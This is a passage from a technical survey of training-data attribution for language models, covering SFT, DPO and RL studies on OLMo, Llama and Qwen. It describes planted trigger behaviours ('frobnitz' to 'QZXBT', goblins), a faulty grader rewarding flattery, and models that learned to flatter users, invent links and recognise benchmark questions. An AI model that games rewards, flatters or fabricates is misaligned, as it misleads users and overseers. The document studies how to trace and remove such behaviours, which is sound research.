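### Taught or drawn out

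Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the behaviours that removal did not affect. The training effect may be spread thinly over all the data, as with the arithmetic problems that each weakened refusals slightly. Or the mid-trained model may already have had these behaviours, and SFT only drew them out by making the model act as an assistant more consistently.

A simple formula shows how a behaviour can be drawn out without being taught. Let a be the share of answers in which the model acts as an assistant, and c the rate of the behaviour among those answers. If the behaviour occurs only in such answers, its overall rate is

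rate = a × c

A model that hasn't had SFT often drifts off the question. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5 per cent of the time by Rosser and Lee's measure, and the fine-tuned one 49 per cent. Suppose that both models present two sides in 60 per cent of their usable answers. The overall rate would then rise from 9 to 29 per cent, although c, the rate among usable answers, would not change. Every document that made the model a better assistant would have contributed to the rise, but none would have taught it to present two sides.

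Training on coding problems alone should produce the behaviours if their causes are spread thinly across many documents, or if training draws out behaviours the model already had. Both explanations also fit another of Rosser and Lee's results. When they removed more and more documents in the order the judge ranked them for two-sided answers, the behaviour declined about as fast as when they removed documents at random.

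Tests that involve no training can separate the two explanations. Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," to help it answer as an assistant. In a separate check, they compared only usable answers. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap between the two models. A gap remained for bold type, valid feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on coding problems.

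They also took answers from the official SFT model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the behaviour too, which suggests that SFT had only elicited a behaviour the model already had. The exceptions were refusal and valid feelings, which SFT seems to have taught.

So the second explanation fits most of these behaviours, but not all. SFT apparently taught the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, yet removing the top-ranked documents had no effect on this behaviour. The examples that taught it may be spread over many documents, or the rankings may have missed the right ones.

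The starting checkpoint also matters. Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments on the OLMo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training, which almost never gives a usable assistant answer. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviours. Removing top-ranked documents worked somewhat better than before, especially removing the top 10 per cent for valid feelings. We would expect this if mid-training had supplied part of the behaviour in the earlier experiments. However, the models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants, so some of the improvement may come from a lower *a* rather than a lower *c*.

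This may also be true of models other than OLMo. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team does not extend this claim to other model families.

Anyone with two checkpoints can run the same tests before ranking any data. If the earlier checkpoint shows the behaviour when given a suitable opening, the search should be for whatever made the model more likely to answer that way, and that may be most of the training data.

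### Why the two studies differ

The results agree more than they appear to. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 is a change in refusals, and refusal is the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reduce by removing data. Refusals depend on an unusual kind of example, because coding problems and science questions rarely give a model reason to refuse. By contrast, almost any kind of answer can present both sides or use bold type.

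The two studies also started from very different checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri started from OLMo 2 before DPO, which was already an assistant, so *a* hardly changed and almost all of the difference was in *c*. They also excluded prompts that this checkpoint had already answered harmfully when they built the behaviour-change vector. Rosser and Lee compared an assistant with a model that mostly did not act as one, and much of the difference they measured was a change in *a*.

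Preference data also make attribution easier, because subtracting one answer's activations from the other's removes much of what the two share. An SFT document has only one answer, so its score mixes the behaviour with the subject, the format and everything else in the text.

The scale of training may matter as well. Xiao and Aranguri repeated the full DPO run, while Rosser and Lee trained a LoRA adapter on a small sample. The official OLMo 3 model gives usable answers 98 per cent of the time, twice as often as Rosser and Lee's model. Removing data might have different effects in the full SFT run.

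OLMo 2 also learned to use more bold type and write longer greetings during DPO, but Xiao and Aranguri did not check these changes by retraining, because each check takes another full DPO run. Evidence from a different model suggests that removing training data might have reduced the bold type. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the OLMo developers' SFT data and then on their preference data. DPO made bold type, tables, emojis and dashes more common. Leaving the relevant tokens out of DPO training brought formatting back towards its level before DPO, usually with little loss of accuracy. It often also reduced kinds of formatting they had not targeted.

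Changes to the data can therefore sometimes affect a model's use of bold type. Whether they do seems to depend on the stage of training and on what the model could already do when that stage began, though a comparison between different models and different edits can't settle this.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Changing training examples can have a large effect even when removing them has little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of altering SFT data. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Using EK-FAC and 300 test questions, they ranked the SFT examples by influence on abstention and took 2.5 per cent of the data from each end. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the answers with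 ones that either declined to answer or encouraged the model to answer.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting them moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the unmodified model scored 79.2 per cent, where a higher score is safer:

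| Change to the examples | Top of the ranking | Bottom of the ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4% | 78.4% | 76.3% |
| Double the weight | 77.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 88.0% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Rewrite to encourage compliance | 33.4% | 47.1% | 34.6% |

Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered the score less than deleting random examples did, although the top-ranked examples are the ones that should strengthen refusals most. Reddy and colleagues made models safer by removing top-scored examples, but they removed a fifth of the data, eight times as much as in this test.

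Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals raised the score by almost 9 points, while rewriting random examples the same way barely changed it. Rewriting the top-ranked examples also made the model less useful. Its score on XSTest, which measures how models handle safe prompts that look dangerous, fell from 51.6 to 25.2 per cent. When the aim was instead to make the model comply more, rewriting random examples worked about as well on these jailbreak prompts as rewriting the top-ranked ones, but the top-ranked ones had a much larger effect on another benchmark, HarmBench.

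The success of rewriting does not confirm the influence scores. Suppose an original answer raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.01 and its replacement raises them by 0.1. Deleting the example lowers the log-odds by 0.01, while rewriting it raises them by 0.09. Almost all of the effect of rewriting comes from an answer that was not in the data when the behaviour arose. Luo and colleagues also distinguish the effect of rewriting from that of deletion, and use influence only to choose which examples to rewrite.

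Their experiments show that this is a useful way to choose which examples to rewrite. For comparison, they also selected the examples whose activations lay furthest along a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting those worked about as well for reducing abstention, but much less well for increasing it. Many of those examples probably contained refusals already, so replacing one refusal with another taught the model little.

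Swapping the answers in a preference pair is also a form of rewriting, and in OLMo 2 it gave the lowest rate of harmful answers for any set of 30,000 pairs. Replacing answers is often the better way to repair a model, but removal is a more relevant test of what caused a change because it adds nothing new to the data. Rewriting also needs a clear opposite. A refusal can replace compliance, but it is less obvious what should replace a liberal lean that comes from coding problems.

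### Predicting changes before training

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, claims it can do attribution in advance. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announces a product it is building, the company says it can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, find the responsible data and prevent unwanted effects. The supporting research is the study by Bhalla and colleagues, who work on these tools. Its authors include Aranguri, who is also at Goodfire and co-wrote the OLMo 2 study.

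Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of the model before DPO into features, and group features that tend to occur together. They also group the preference pairs by the content of their answers. For each group of pairs, they measure how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset. If the result is large and positive, they predict that DPO will strengthen those features in that context.

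They tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B with about 260,000 preference pairs, by comparing answers from before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9), which is the figure Goodfire advertises. R² was 0.58 for a version of the method that predicts changes on particular kinds of prompt.

The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds because DPO trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and Bhalla and colleagues measured the changes on prompts from the training dataset. We would expect features of the preferred answers to become more common on those prompts. Knowing which features is still useful, but the prediction concerns groups of features, and a person or a language model has to decide what behaviour they represent. The correlation also doesn't show that removing the associated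 pairs would prevent the change.

The predictions did point to a real problem. In many pairs in the preference data, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, often one framed as fiction. After DPO, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests. Goodfire says that debugging the data or the training process can keep the benefits of DPO without this loss of safety. In the experiments, however, only *reward shaping* restored refusals fairly consistently without also making the models refuse harmless requests. This method subtracts a penalty for the unwanted feature from the reward that DPO optimises, which changes the training objective and leaves the data unchanged.

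Goodfire also cites a test in which Bhalla and colleagues planted a behaviour. They rewrote answers for 5 per cent of the SFT prompts and created new preference pairs for 5 per cent of the DPO prompts, so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of standard tasks, and several interventions greatly reduced this. But the researchers had built their goblin detector from answers written to show the trait, so the experiment is a better test of suppressing a known behaviour than of discovering an unknown one.

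The behaviours that would be hardest to notice in ordinary testing were also the hardest to fix. The version of the method for particular kinds of prompt found pairs that encouraged the model to flatter people with nonsensical physics theories, write a questionable kind of fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions, and add links, almost all invented, when asked about sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after DPO. The best intervention for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. Goodfire acknowledges that it only partly fixed the links and the flattery.

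The fan fiction case shows why removal can fail even if the method has found the right pairs. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned to write these stories during SFT, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that encouraged fan fiction in general, made it more willing to do so.

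## What changes when the model generates its own training data?

SFT and DPO data exist before training starts, so leaving out one example changes the model but not the other examples. In online reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own examples as it trains. At each step it writes answers, called *rollouts*, to some prompts, a grader gives each rollout a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Leaving out one rollout changes the model, which then writes different rollouts for the rest of the window.

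### What one rollout contributes

The basic method is the *policy gradient*. For a rollout y, the step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ A ∇log p(y)

where A is the rollout's *advantage*, a number for how much better its reward was than expected. Without A, this would be an SFT step on the model's own answer. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

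Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

To first order, training on a rollout y changes a behaviour measure f by ηₜ A ∇f · ∇log p(y), which is TracIn's gradient dot product multiplied by the advantage A. Training on a rollout that shows the behaviour can therefore reduce that behaviour, if the rollout's reward was below its group's average. For example, searching the training log for flattering answers would find both those that increased flattery and those that reduced it.

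The result also depends on how we remove a rollout from its group. If we delete the successful answer before computing the advantages, the other three have equal rewards, so the group contributes nothing to the update. If we delete only its gradient, the update still makes the other three answers less likely.

### Replaying the log or rerunning the training

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, deletes only the gradient. The rollout stays in the history, but its update gets a weight of zero. What happens next can mean two different things. *Replay* continues training on the later rollouts in the log:

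replay effect = f(θₙ without z's update, same later rollouts) − f(θₙ)

This is the single-run removal effect used for fixed data. *Intervention* keeps the history up to z's step and then lets the changed model write its own rollouts. Because sampling is random, the comparison is between averages over possible futures:

interventional effect = average f(θₙ) without z's update − average f(θₙ) with it

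Suppose a model either flatters the user or answers plainly, and a faulty grader gives flattery a reward of 1 and plain answers 0. Let x be the log-odds of flattery, starting at 0, let the learning rate be 2, and use the reward itself as the advantage. The gradient of log p for a flattering answer is 1 − p, and a plain answer causes no update. In the first step the model flatters, which raises x to 1 and the flattery rate from 50 to 73 per cent. The second step can go either way:

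| Second answer | Chance, first update kept | Final flattery rate | Chance, first update removed | Final flattery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flattering | 73% | 82% | 50% | 73% |
| plain | 27% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| average | | 80% | | 62% |

If the log contains a second flattering answer, replaying it without the first update lowers the final rate from 82 to 73 per cent, a fall of 9 points. Rerunning the second step, so that the changed model writes a new answer, lowers the average final rate from 80 to 62 per cent, a fall of 18 points. Replay misses half of the effect because it trains the changed model on a flattering answer that it might not have written.

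Averaging the replay effect over both possible logs gives a fall of 13 points. The remaining 5 points arise because the second answer is now less likely to be flattering. Rege proves more generally that, for small changes in the weight, the interventional effect is the average replay effect plus a correction for how the change shifts the probabilities of the possible futures.

The two effects can have opposite signs. In a case adapted from Rege's proof, a learner chooses between two levers that both always give a reward of 1. It starts with a 25 per cent chance of pulling the left one. Its update divides the reward by the probability of the choice, so unlikely choices cause larger updates. The learner first pulls left, which raises its chance of pulling left to 50 per cent. The second update is much larger and moves that chance to 98.2 per cent after a left pull or 1.8 per cent after a right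 pull.

Without the first update, the learner would enter the second step with a 25 per cent chance of pulling left. Replaying a left pull from there raises that chance to 99.9 per cent, and replaying a right pull lowers it to 2.3 per cent. Both results are slightly higher than with the first update included, so under replay the first update appears to have made pulling left less likely. But a learner at 25 per cent usually pulls right, so when we rerun the second step and let the learner choose its own pull, removing the first update lowers the average final chance of pulling left from 50 to 27 per cent.

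### When the log is enough

With fixed data, the average replay effect equals the interventional effect, because the model has no influence on what it sees next. Rege shows that when the model does influence its data, replays alone cannot in general determine the interventional effect. Even the original probability of every possible future and the result of replaying each one are not enough without also knowing how a change in the model would alter those probabilities.

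The effect can be recovered if the model influences later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known. RL on a language model often comes close to this. The prompts come from a fixed list, the grader doesn't change, and anyone with the parameters can compute the probability of an answer. One can then reweight each recorded future by

(probability of its answers under the changed model) / (probability under the original model)

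If the prompts or rewards also depend on the model's parameters in an unknown way, the log is no longer enough.

Even in the favourable case, the result assumes we know how often each future follows the same history, but a developer usually has only one run. In the flattery example, the final rate estimated from one recorded future is 50 per cent if the second answer was flattering and 93 per cent if it was plain. Only the average over many such futures is 62 per cent. The ratio is also a product over all later rollouts, so a few futures can dominate the average in a long training run.

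A small learning rate makes the problem less serious. For a two-lever learner whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege proves that the gap between intervention and average replay shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the effects themselves shrink only in proportion to it. With a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 2, the flattery example has an interventional effect of 2.49 points and an average replay effect of 2.43. But the bound on the gap also grows with the square of the number of later steps, so it is of little use for a long window.

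Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, measured how much the correction matters in practice. They extended unrolling to RL by adding a term for the change in later rollouts. If δ is the gap between the parameters with and without the removed update, and δ₀ is its value when the model wrote the current batch, each step changes δ to

(I − ηH) δ − η × average over the batch of [ ∇ℓ(z) (∇log p(z) · δ₀) ]

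The first part is ordinary unrolling. The second gives each rollout more or less weight depending on whether the changed model would have been more or less likely to generate it.

They tested this on two simulated robots over two rounds of training, each consisting of collecting a batch and then updating on it. For each of 100 random subsets of the data, they retrained 32 times without that subset, letting the changed model collect new data. The LDS was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the new term made almost no difference. In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, they used a learning rate 50 times higher, and the estimates correlated with measured removal effects at 0.69 with the term and 0.46 without it, compared with 0.54 for TracIn. The 0.46 and 0.54 are each uncertain by about 0.16, but the pattern is what Rege's result on learning rates would suggest.

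Two rounds are too few to show whether the correction builds up over a long run. An LDS of about 0.2 is also far below what unrolling achieves on short windows of fixed data, so even the better scores only weakly predict the effect of removing rollouts.

### Scoring only the latest batch

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, takes several limited steps on it and then collects a new batch. They avoid the question of later rollouts by scoring only the records in the latest batch, before the model generates another. The scores are gradient dot products computed with the current model. In a game or robot simulation, a record is one action in one situation; for a language model, it is a prompt with a whole answer.

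The behaviour measure can be the log-probability of a particular action. One study used this measure in a driving simulation to examine how a model learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the highest-scoring records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage, or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the highest-scoring records also came from similar traffic situations. Once the model had nearly finished learning, the scores were mostly noise.

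To find records that help or harm learning in general, they use a measure of expected reward:

f(θ) = average over the batch of [ A × log p(action) ]

The records with the most negative scores often had inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, the researchers estimated the true advantages by continuing the game many times from the same situation. Many of the harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign, so PPO was rewarding bad moves or punishing good ones.

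They then removed negatively scored records from each batch before training on it. Across several games and simulations, this matched the best performance of standard training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. Removing records at random made training worse. They also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. Filtering discarded about half of the rollouts and outperformed standard training in fewer than half as many rounds, which cut the total time to about a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies similar filtering to other PPO training of language models.

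Liu and colleagues filtered rollouts over windows of up to five rounds, using unrolling without the term for changed rollouts. On six games and simulations, their method needed 43 per cent fewer rollouts on average than standard training. In the toxicity task, it was more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' filter, but both methods discarded far fewer rollouts in that comparison than Hu and colleagues had discarded in their own work.

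Retraining without the low-scored rollouts is a useful check on whether they hold back the reward, but it is much weaker evidence about where an unwanted behaviour came from. At the start of a round, the gradient of f is the average policy gradient of the batch, so a rollout's score mostly reflects whether it pushes the model in the same direction as the others. If a faulty grader rewards flattery in most groups, the flattering rollouts push in the same direction and the filter will tend to keep them. Scores for the latest batch also don't measure the influence of rollouts from a hundred rounds earlier, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation.

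### Looking for a planted behaviour

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a language model a planted behaviour. The test software, BehaviorTrace, trains Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT". A short SFT stage with ten examples introduces the association, and GRPO then runs for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts are eligible for a large bonus, which they receive if they contain QZXBT. The attribution method has to identify the rollouts that received this bonus.

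Retraining supports this choice of ground truth, although it used earlier runs in which the bonus was available throughout. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of QZXBT on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for the three random seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. In the main runs, which differed only in seed, the final rate was 100, 40 and 70 per cent.

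The first test used one gradient per training step, shared by all the rollouts in that step. Nautiyal took as many top-ranked rollouts as there were boosted ones and counted how many of them had received the bonus. As a control, he also ranked steps by the length of their gradient, without using any target behaviour:

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Best attribution method | 40% | 39% | 42% |
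| Gradient length only | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Highest possible | 58% | 57% | 55% |

The attribution methods beat chance by a factor of four to five, but gradient length did about as well, because in GRPO a group whose answers all get the same reward has no gradient. The bonus creates differences in reward, so steps with boosted rollouts tend to have large gradients, whatever behaviour the bonus rewards. Among the early steps that had any gradient, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance. The methods had identified the steps on which the model learned something, but not the rollouts that taught it QZXBT.

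A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' approach looked only at recent rollouts. It could not find any of the boosted ones, because the bonus had ended 800 steps before training did.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout at step 100 and tested how often each method ranked an answer with QZXBT above an answer to the same prompt without it. A random ranking would get 50 per cent of pairs right. At that step, 82 to 93 per cent of answers contained the word, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by their average log-probability did at least as well as the gradient methods. After correcting for this, the direction of the gradient got 49, 62 and 63 per cent of pairs right for the three seeds, and its length got 73, 52 and 74 per cent. Sampling new answers from the same seed-1 checkpoint changed the 62 per cent to 53. Because the results varied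 this much, a study with one seed and one set of samples could have reached a very different conclusion.

For this second test, Nautiyal generated new answers from the saved checkpoint because the logs contained only hashes of the original training rollouts' text. The results therefore show how well gradients detect answers that contain the behaviour, not whether they identify the rollouts that caused it. A text search for QZXBT would detect those answers perfectly. Attribution would be more useful for a behaviour without a marker like this, but the experiment did not test such a behaviour.

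The one consistent result was that the gradient of the QZXBT token aligned with a target built from real answers containing the word, with average cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When the target instead put the word at the start of an artificial reply, the cosines were near zero or negative. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, in which a few relevant tokens have little weight. But some agreement was to be expected, because the successful comparison was between gradients for the same word in similar contexts.

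To trace a change in an RL run, a developer needs the records that fixed-data attribution requires, plus the text of every rollout, its reward and advantage, and its probability under the model that generated it. The developer needs to save the rollouts during training, because regenerating them later from a checkpoint produces new samples rather than the ones that updated the model.
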